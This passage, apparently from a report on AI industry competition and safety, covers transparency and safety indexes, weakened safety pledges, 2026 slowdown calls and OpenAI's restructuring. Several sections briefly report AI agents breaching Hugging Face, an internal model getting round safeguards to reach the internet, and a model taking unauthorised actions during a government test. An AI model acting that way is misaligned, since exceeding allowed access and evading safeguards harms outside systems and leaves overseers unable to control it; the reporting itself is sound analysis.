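Much of the fall in the average score since 2024 may come from changes in the index. Only nine questions stayed the same, and some of the others became stricter. A company could previously earn a point by describing its model's abilities in general terms, but it now has to list the ones it specifically trained for. The researchers also graded Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and without those three the average would have been about 46. In 2024, 14 companies filled in reports for the index, often revealing things they had never published. Only seven filled in reports in 2025, and the researchers had to search for the other companies' information themselves.

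Some of the decline reflects companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power and energy it used to train its 2024 model but not its 2025 model. Harder questions also can't explain why some companies' scores rose while others fell. IBM gained at least ten points, while OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and the French company Mistral 37.

Competition may be one reason for the secrecy. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies treat their computing power as an advantage over rivals, and they found that the developers thought to use the most reveal the least about it. Lawsuits may be another reason, because authors and publishers are suing several developers for copying their work, and describing the training data could help them in court. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, which helps to sell them, but only four published the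 results of risk tests when they released a model. Although the threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to be careful, it also discourages them from publishing what their tests found.

*Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, concludes that transparency depends mainly on each company's priorities rather than on industry-wide incentives. The wide range of scores supports this only in part, because the companies do not all face the same incentives. The four that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that serve mainly consumers averaged 23. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask questions that most consumers would not.

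IBM also isn't competing with the frontier developers for the lead in general capability. It said the model that Wan and colleagues graded cost $10 million to build, far too little to compete for that lead. The five graded companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues think such companies want to avoid ranking embarrassingly low but gain little from ranking very high.

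### Grades for safety

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on judgement. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and harm already done. The experts decided for themselves how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The institute averaged their grades, counting an A as 4 and an F as 0.

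The table compares the eight companies that appear in both indexes.

| Company | Transparency in 2025, out of 100 | Change since 2024 | Safety score, summer 2026 | Safety grade since winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | 2.66 | Unchanged |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | 2.28 | Lower |
| Google | 41 | −6 | 2.01 | Unchanged |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | 1.32 | Higher |
| Alibaba | 26 | New | 0.87 | Unchanged |
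| xAI | 14 | New | 0.65 | Lower |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New | 0.47 | Lower |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | 0.33 | New |

The ninth company, the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 0.88, and its grade also fell. OpenAI's fall was slight, since a C+ is worth 2.3. DeepSeek ranks fourth of the eight for transparency but seventh for safety, so a company can be fairly open about how it builds its models while publishing little about how it controls their dangers.

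Every company's lowest or joint-lowest grade was for what the institute calls existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. None scored above a D+. Meta, DeepSeek and xAI failed this category and had also been among the worst performers in the previous edition, as Kulp (2025) reported in *It's 'kind of jarring'*.

The index contains one direct sign of competitive pressure, the experts' finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development, in some cases by making restraint depend on what rivals do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as voluntary safeguards starting to weaken before governments had put a lasting alternative in place.

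The grades are weaker evidence about competition. Meta's grade improved while xAI's fell in the same market. Meta and Mistral lost the most points on transparency, while Anthropic and Google, both much closer to the lead, lost only a few. If tighter competition were the main cause, the companies competing most closely for first place should have changed the most. Almost every large developer faces strong rivals, so there is no comparison group of similar companies unaffected by competition.

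The institute's scoring also reflects its own views. Companies earn credit on one of its 37 indicators for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it can be made safe. They earn credit on another for answering the institute's questionnaire, which xAI returned for earlier editions but not for this one. The institute acknowledges that it has to take companies' reports on trust, and that it often cannot tell whether a company's safety work is poor or just unpublished.

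### Do disclosure laws change the scores?

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their work. A code of practice explaining how to comply took effect in August 2025, and companies became liable to penalties a year later. Developers that had signed the code, fully or in part, scored 11 points higher for transparency than those that hadn't, but Wan and colleagues think the code came too late to affect how much companies disclosed in 2025. The difference may exist because more open companies were more willing to sign.

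By mid-2026 there were more signs of an effect. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller safety frameworks, either new or updated, as European and American deadlines approached. These set out which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. But some still lacked measurable limits, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release. Mistral had signed the European code in full but still had not published a framework.

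The law seems to have changed what several companies write, but there is less evidence that it has changed how they make decisions. Both indexes rely on evidence from before the European penalties began. American paper mills cut their pollution after a regulator fined one of them, but not after formal warnings, so later editions of the indexes will be a better test of whether the law changes decisions.

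Disclosure can also increase while competition is intense. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), a Bloomberg column, cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, which found that developers published a safety report for only 3.6% of them, or about 31. Since then, the Chinese company Tencent has published an 81-page report on its latest model that includes outside evaluations, and DeepSeek has commissioned an outside test of whether one of its models could escape human control. Thorbecke attributes the change partly to the debate abroad and partly to pressure within China, where officials have announced plans for a law covering AI from development to use. If that is right, companies in close competition disclosed more partly because they expected regulation.

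### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the US government persuaded 15 companies to make eight voluntary commitments on AI, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Their promises included having people try to provoke dangerous behaviour in their models, sharing information about risks and protecting their models from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues turned these promises into 30 yes-or-no tests and searched each company's publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence that it had met them.

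The average score was a little over 50%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%, though Apple had only five months to act. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Some of the other signatories hardly develop their own models, so parts of the commitments did not fit them well.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. But companies had promised only to protect the weights, not to publish how they did so. When Wan and colleagues later asked developers about weight protection, some described their precautions for the first time, and eight of the 13 companies in that index earned the point. A zero in the White House study may therefore mean that a company protected its weights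 without disclosing how, or that it did nothing.

High scores are also hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues did not measure what the companies were doing before they signed, so OpenAI might have earned most of its 83% without making any promise. Researchers could check the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme against official pollution records, but no such public record exists for AI safety. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on such promises about six months after making them.

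### What experts expect

Researchers have also asked experts how dangerous they think the competition is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which people answer the same questions in several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round.

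For each of 24 risks, the experts estimated the probability of five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

Competitive dynamics, defined as a race that makes developers or states more likely to release unsafe systems, tied for the most severe risk, with an average of 3.49 out of 5. AI with dangerous capabilities and the use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks scored the same. On average, the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of leading to catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as they were. The 95% confidence interval for that average runs from 12.0% to 21.6%. Individual experts' estimates varied much more, especially for the worst outcomes.

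The experts thought the chance of catastrophe from competition would fall to about 7% if governments and organisations took practical, affordable precautions. That would be a reduction of well over half, whereas they expected the same precautions to reduce the risks from dangerous capabilities and from weapons by a little under half. The experts may therefore see competition as more manageable than the other two. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately described the precautions vaguely, so each expert may have imagined different ones.

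Experts rated only the risks they felt qualified to judge, and people who study a danger may worry about it more than others do. A separate question let every expert pick their three greatest concerns from the full list, and competitive dynamics did not make the top five. The researchers also warn that specialists tend to give higher probabilities for extreme events than forecasters with good track records do.

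The study is better evidence of how much experts fear a race than of whether competition makes companies careless, because the definition the experts were given already assumed that competition has this effect. An expert who thought competition had little effect on safety could express that only by predicting little harm.

### What employees say

Senior leaders at AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 statement about the pressure on companies not to slow down alone. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, names Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. These signatories share responsibility for how fast their companies move, so they have more reason than a junior engineer to blame competition.

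The signatories' main worry was AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control them. They wanted an international effort to develop the means of slowing down, but did not ask any company to slow down yet, so signing did not commit anyone to a major sacrifice. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause.

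Agreement among employees of rival companies is striking, but the signatories selected themselves, and a list of names does not show how many colleagues read the statement and disagreed. The statement followed OpenAI's disclosure that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and this timing suggests that fear of losing control mattered as well as competition.

Testimony is more convincing when it goes against the speaker's interests. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced he was leaving the company because he did not want to contribute to its race with OpenAI. He agreed with the signatories that the companies were racing, but did not accept this as an excuse. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. He put the chance that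 AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Neither man had anything obvious to gain by saying this, although people who choose to work on AI safety are probably more worried than their colleagues.

By November the concern had spread to unreleased models. Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

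Those answers suggest staff can push against competitive pressure, at least when they clearly see the danger. But some employees were debating whether to keep the most advanced models for internal use only. Doing so would lengthen the gap between internal use and release. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a longer gap makes a shared slow pace harder to sustain. Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

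### Telling a reason from an excuse

A company's claim that its rivals leave it no choice could be both true and convenient. One way to test the claim is to see how the company reacts to a rule that would also bind its rivals. Larch skipped its tests only because it would have lost contracts to a faster rival. If a law made every company run the tests, Larch would keep the contracts and gain the $20 million that the tests were worth to it, so it should support the law as long as the tests cost less than $20 million to run. If it lobbied against the law anyway, it would have to have a reason other than the rival.

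By that test, at least one developer has a mixed record. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. According to Axios, he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. The Future of Life Institute's experts found that public statements by leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match their companies' positions on legislation.

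A company that lobbies against a law may still face the competitive pressure it describes. It might think that a particular audit would be expensive and useless, or that a state law would burden it without restraining developers in China. Opposition to a cheap, well-designed rule that clearly covered all its main rivals would be stronger evidence that the pressure is invented.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development, although no rival had agreed to do the same, and shut down the unreleased model involved. It evidently had some freedom to act alone despite competition, at least for a while and after a public embarrassment. The pause was much more limited than the long, industry-wide slowdown that many employees had in mind, so both the pause and their complaint can be genuine.

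Private documents from the time of a decision are usually better evidence of motive than later public statements. Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk in May 2015, months before they helped found OpenAI. He wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

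Altman's email supports the claim that fear of a rival shaped what OpenAI's founders did. He may have been trying to win over a wealthy backer, but he could not have been making excuses for a company that did not yet exist. The fear was about who would control the technology, since the founders had no customers to lose in 2015, and it led them to start another competitor.

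## Case reports: safety promises under competition

Private emails can reveal a company's motives, but few become public, whereas anyone can compare a company's promises with its actions. Frontier developers have weakened several of their safety promises and have often blamed competition. Nobody can observe how the same company would have acted without rivals, so to judge that explanation, it helps to ask what else had changed by then and whether the company had kept its promise earlier under similar competition.

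### Google and AI weapons

In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Many employees objected when they found out. Kate Conger reported in *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018) that almost 4,000 had signed a petition and about a dozen were resigning. In June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then published *AI at Google: our principles* (2018), which listed four kinds of AI that the company would not build, including weapons and other technology meant mainly to injure people. Pichai added that Google would still work with the armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

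The pledge may have cost Google some business. That October it decided not to bid for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked some of the necessary government certifications, so it might not have won anyway.

In February 2025 Google dropped its list of prohibited AI uses, which had included weapons. James Manyika, a senior Google executive, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, explained the change in *Responsible AI: Our 2024 report and ongoing work* (2025). They described a global competition for leadership in AI, argued that democracies should lead, and said companies should help build AI that supports national security. Google now promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. This was a much looser limit than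 a ban on weapons, because international law permits many of them.

Manyika and Hassabis were writing about competition between countries, but Google also faced pressure from other companies. OpenAI had removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024. That November, Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies, and Anthropic began supplying them through the software company Palantir. If Google kept refusing military work, its rivals could take it.

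Yet Google also had rivals for military work when it made its pledge in 2018, as Amazon and Microsoft both wanted the cloud contract. The direct financial reward in 2025 also looks small. That July the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which is less than 0.1% of the annual revenue of Google's parent company. Google had already won a share of a $9 billion military cloud contract in 2022, while the pledge was in force.

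The position of Google's staff had changed more. In April 2024 the company dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against a contract with the Israeli government, and it kept the contract. Donald Trump had also returned to office two weeks before Google dropped the pledge, and had quickly revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety. Competition probably made military work more attractive, but the loss of the pressure that had produced the pledge explains the timing better.

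### Safety policies that mention rivals

OpenAI has revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, to take account of what rivals do. Anthropic has done the same with its own, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Company | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023: release a model only if its risk, with safeguards in place, is "medium" or lower | April 2025: OpenAI may require weaker safeguards if a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable ones |
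| Anthropic | September 2023: pause training if safeguards are not ready for a more capable model | February 2026: delay development if the risk of catastrophe is significant and Anthropic has a significant lead |

To weaken its safeguards under the new clause, OpenAI must confirm that a rival has really changed the level of danger, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI reasoned that its own precautions achieve less once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere.

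How much less depends on who gets past each company's safeguards. Suppose 1,000 people want help with a cyberattack and try both Larch's model and Alder's. Alder's safeguards stop half of them, so 500 succeed there. If Larch's safeguards stop 99% and fail independently of Alder's, five of the 500 people Alder stopped get help from Larch, for a total of 505. If Larch relaxes its safeguards so that they stop only 60%, 200 of those 500 get help, and the total rises to 700, which is not a negligible increase. But if the same skilled people beat both sets of safeguards, everyone who gets past Larch's would also have got past Alder's, and the total is 500 whether or not Larch relaxes. OpenAI would need to know which case it was in before it could honestly use the clause.

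A company with such a clause may lower its standards only after a rival has. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI instead promised to stop competing with a rival project and help it if that project was careful, shared OpenAI's values and came close to building AGI first.

Separate evidence suggests that OpenAI was in a hurry. Four days before OpenAI published the new framework, Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that testers had been getting days to examine new models instead of months. People familiar with the testing blamed pressure to release quickly. OpenAI said automated tests had made the process more efficient, which could explain part of the reduction even without competition.

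Anthropic's policy changed more gradually than the table suggests. The 2023 version already had an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe with AI. In October 2024 the company added that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. In that case, it promised to push the US government to regulate. This provision was close to the clause OpenAI adopted six months later.

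The February 2026 revision went further by making delay depend on Anthropic's position in the race. In *Exclusive: Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Billy Perrigo that promises to act alone made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic argued in the policy that if careful developers stop and others don't, the least careful will set the pace. It also promised to publish more about risks and to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts.

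That reasoning resembles the model of Armstrong and his co-authors, in which a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. It is also a reasonable reply to the claim that a pause by one company would make the world safer. But Anthropic decides for itself whether its lead is significant. Several developers within a few months of each other could all conclude that nobody has a significant lead, so none would have to wait.

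Anthropic also gave other reasons for the revision: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had been slow to legislate, and one company could not achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. A developer with no rivals would still have had the problems with tests and safeguards, and might have rewritten its policy because of them. But it would have had no reason to mention a lead, so competition explains that clause better than it explains the revision as a whole.

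### The calls to slow down

Less than seven months later, on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face, and feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet.

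He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some of this coordination might be illegal.
3. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China.

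Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders to check that they had, but he did not propose stopping. He also set a limit on how much democracies should slow down. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Amodei thought slowing by more than the American lead over China would let Chinese projects pull ahead. This limit applies Anthropic's February condition to countries instead of companies.

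His main rivals responded within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", the phrase from the employees' July statement. Hassabis said that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Altman made the largest practical commitment, promising that OpenAI would also let in outside evaluators. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops.

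President Trump pushed back against a slowdown, and his administration did not want the United States to lose its edge over China. ABC News listed his opposition, competition and the pursuit of profit among the obstacles to a coordinated effort. But in his November follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) credited a White House accord on superintelligence with recommending steps similar to embedded evaluators. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that China had called the proposed slowdown a "Cold War tactic".

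### The antitrust suit

Six days after the essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google in a federal court in California. They alleged that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. They asked for an injunction and three times their losses. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) mentions possible harm to paying subscribers.

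Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on executives' public statements. Amodei had written that the companies would need a narrow legal waiver to discuss some safety matters. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead, but they do not claim that the safety concerns were fake.

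Felstead had warned in 2025 that fear of competition law could discourage this kind of cooperation. Even if the plaintiffs lose, their suit makes it riskier for companies to agree on restraint than for one company to hold back alone. That is unfortunate if the models of a race are right, because a company acting alone loses more ground and reduces the danger less. But the consumers' complaint is not frivolous. Competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly can charge the same price for a worse product, and a court cannot take their word that the agreement is about safety.

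### Which slowdowns actually happened?

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that both companies had slowed some of their work before Amodei's first essay. More delays followed, and the table includes those the companies confirmed.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Action | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to August | OpenAI | Paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its newest models for about two weeks | Its agents' breach of Hugging Face and of its own research systems |
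| Summer | Anthropic | Paused training of unreleased models for several weeks | Two incidents, including unauthorised actions by a model during a British government test |
| August | OpenAI | Cut computing power for its Astra-class models by 59.2% in a week | Early evidence of critical hacking ability |
| September | OpenAI | Delayed training of its most powerful models | An internal model got round safeguards and reached the internet |
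| November | Anthropic | Put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January | No incident, according to Amodei |

In August, OpenAI cut computing power for the models it considered most dangerous but gave other models nearly as much in return. According to 凤凰网's *AI越强，OpenAI和Anthropic为什么反而想踩刹车？* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's figures, other models received 17.2% more computing power in the same week, which offset about 85% of the reduction. These numbers imply that the Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total and that the total fell by only about 2%.

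Until November, every delay followed something alarming that the company had seen in its own models, so a shared promise to slow down cannot explain most of them. The delays show that Anthropic, like OpenAI, could stop part of its training for weeks without waiting for its rivals. Nolan described the two companies as competing to look more attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lost customers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told her that occasional pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify.

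Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported the last delay on 30 November. Anthropic also began experimenting with a 14-day wait between training each model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, so the company's own wait is less than a quarter as long. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) lists several other measures. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models to safety and security, with more than 100 others to follow. It had held back the public release of some models until it could better detect misuse, and limited the internal use of another.

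### Faster development after a call for restraint

On 5 November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a finding that seems to conflict with calls to slow AI development. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The company had invited METR to study its internal data and interview its staff. METR's researchers ruled out growth in computing power as the cause and thought the most likely cause was help from AI itself.

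The estimate is uncertain, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. The estimate may also apply only to well-defined tasks that a computer can grade, since progress on messier work is harder to measure.

METR's findings do not show that Anthropic broke its word. METR received data from mid-August to late October and compared progress over about a year, of which only the last six weeks or so came after Amodei's essay. A slowdown in those weeks would barely have affected a yearly comparison. Amodei had also said that progress would still seem fast. A company whose rate of progress had doubled in a year could slow down by a quarter and still be progressing 50% faster than a year earlier.

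In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but it also found reasons for outsiders to keep checking. It thought Anthropic's public risk report from August understated how much the company's work had sped up, and it considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

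Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." This is unusually direct evidence of competition limiting safety work, because the company gave rivalry as its reason for a specific decision. The reason may also be a good one, since publishing a method that speeds up research would help other developers move faster too.

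In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers track a less revealing measure, perplexity, which gauges how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. According to InfoQ, the logarithms he published fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for later models. Companies could agree not to go below a certain figure until their methods of monitoring models had improved. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then called for limiting how far AI may exceed human abilities and raising the limit as safety research advances.

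By December, according to Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI were sharing data on how fast their models were improving, but disagreed about how to measure this and when to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can keep to a shared slow pace only if each notices when another speeds up. A common measure could help them do this. Perplexity would work as that measure only if a company could not improve its models' more dangerous abilities without changing their perplexity.

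### Safety or market position?

Some critics think the calls served the companies that made them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting Amodei set the pace while his company is winning that race and preparing to sell shares. In September, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the calls were a bid for "regulatory capture" or an election-season trick.

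Sacks later made the more specific accusation that a model law Anthropic had circulated in Congress would cover any AI model trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. Today's most advanced models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many, and even the laws of California and New York start at 10²⁶. Anthropic's version also counted later adjustments to a model toward its threshold. A start-up that modified a downloaded model might therefore have to pay for audits, embedded evaluators and risk reports, which a large developer could easily afford.

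Amodei replies that the regulation he supports falls entirely or disproportionately on frontier companies. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The November delay is some evidence for this, since it is roughly what Sacks had demanded. A company that only wanted to hold back its rivals would have asked for a law and kept training in the meantime.

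But a delay of several weeks is a small sacrifice compared with the benefit of a law that protected Anthropic's position for years, and the delay may have improved the company's reputation just before it sold shares. Anthropic's position on the threshold would be a better test of its motives. Lawmakers could raise the threshold to 10²⁶ or higher without exempting any of the models that worry Amodei most. If Anthropic accepted the change, most of Sacks's objection would disappear, but if it fought to keep the lower figure, his accusation would look much stronger.

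Amodei also claims that competition can spread good practices. When new recruits say they came because of a particular safety practice, he tells them to mention it to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some recruits name the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. His larger objection is that Anthropic has the most influence on other companies when it is ahead, which Amodei admits also speeds up the field. If even the best company's precautions are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, getting everyone to copy them does little to make up for a faster race.

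### A weaker model by choice

To limit misuse, the Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. It accepted a lower score on a hacking test as a result, even though AI developers like to advertise high scores.

Leaving the material out of the training data was probably more useful for Moonshot than it would have been for OpenAI or Anthropic. Those companies run their best models on their own computers, where they can watch for misuse and cut off an attacker. Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, and anyone who downloads them can remove the model's safeguards. Adding knowledge that the model never acquired is harder, although a determined attacker could train it on the missing material.

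Moonshot may have been concerned about misuse, but it may also have wanted to avoid trouble with Chinese officials, who were planning a law on AI, or to reassure foreign businesses. Most customers do not need a model that can attack computers, so the lower score may have lost it few sales. The main exceptions are security companies, which use the same skills to find weaknesses before criminals do. Moonshot's decision is therefore poor evidence of what it would do if a safeguard threatened most of its sales.

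### What a company's reasons can prove

A company's claim that its rivals forced a decision is only weak evidence that they did, because the company might say the same thing if they hadn't. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that competition caused the decision, and that a company would blame its rivals 90% of the time when competition was the cause and 70% of the time when it wasn't. Hearing the company blame its rivals should then raise the observer's estimate only to 56%.

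Actions that hurt the company can be more informative. Suppose a developer with a close rival delays a model. If that would happen 10% of the time when competition decides such matters and 40% of the time when it doesn't, the same observer should lower the estimated probability that competition decides them from 50% to 20%. These percentages are invented, and real observers will disagree about them and about how much a delay hurts the developer, which may be a lot for a leading model and almost nothing for one that was not ready.

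Public promises are also an incomplete sample. A company that fears its rivals may never make a promise that would slow it down, and nobody will record that decision. Competition could therefore have a large effect even if companies kept every promise. News coverage, on the other hand, can make broken promises seem more common than they are, because reporters are more likely to write about a company that abandons a pledge than about one that quietly keeps it.

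Policies with written conditions help with part of the problem, because the company has said in advance how its behaviour would depend on its rivals. Researchers can apply this to Anthropic's next model. If a competitor takes a clear lead before the safety work is finished and Anthropic starts training early, competition will be the most likely reason. If Anthropic waits anyway, it will have shown more restraint than its February policy requires.

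## Case reports: outside pressure on AI companies

Outside pressure is easier to trace than competition because regulators and courts usually put their demands in writing, with dates. Five disputes between 2024 and 2026 are well documented. In four, outsiders wanted an AI company to take more care, while in the fifth the US military wanted fewer limits.

### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit company under the non-profit's control and capped investors' returns, with any profit above the cap going to the non-profit. In December 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced a plan to end this arrangement. The for-profit would run the business itself and become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The non-profit would hold shares and do charitable work in areas such as health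 care and education.

Competition helped produce the plan. OpenAI pointed out that major companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, and said that investors would not supply money on that scale unless they received ordinary shares.

Two state attorneys general had the power to challenge OpenAI's conversion. Kathy Jennings of Delaware had opened a review on 9 October 2024, when news of the conversion first appeared. Under Delaware law she represents a non-profit's intended beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's stated purpose are all of humanity. Rob Bonta of California supervises charitable assets in his state. In April 2025 a group of non-profits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned him to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the group of "serious misconceptions".

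OpenAI's rivals also opposed the conversion. The News International reported that Elon Musk, who owns xAI, was suing to stop it, and that Meta had urged Bonta to block it. Both had a commercial interest in making it harder for OpenAI to raise money, so part of the opposition was competitive.

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the non-profit would keep control after all, and credited civic leaders and talks with the two attorneys general for the decision. The decision reversed a plan OpenAI had published only four months earlier, and Jennings's office gives the same account of the change. Both facts support OpenAI's explanation, even though the company had reason to flatter officials who could still take it to court.

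The talks ended in October 2025. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the original plan, compares the result with what came before.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Terms of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | The non-profit | The company's own board | The non-profit appoints the company's directors and must approve safety and security decisions |
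| Priority | The mission | At best, a balance between mission and profit | The mission alone on safety and security, otherwise a balance |
| Control of AGI once it exists | Reserved for the non-profit | Not mentioned | No special right for the non-profit |
| Promise to stop competing with a careful rival close to AGI | In OpenAI's charter | Not mentioned | Kept, but not in the company's certificate of incorporation |
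| Non-profit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9% to 19% | $130 billion, or 26%, plus a right to more shares if the price rises enough |

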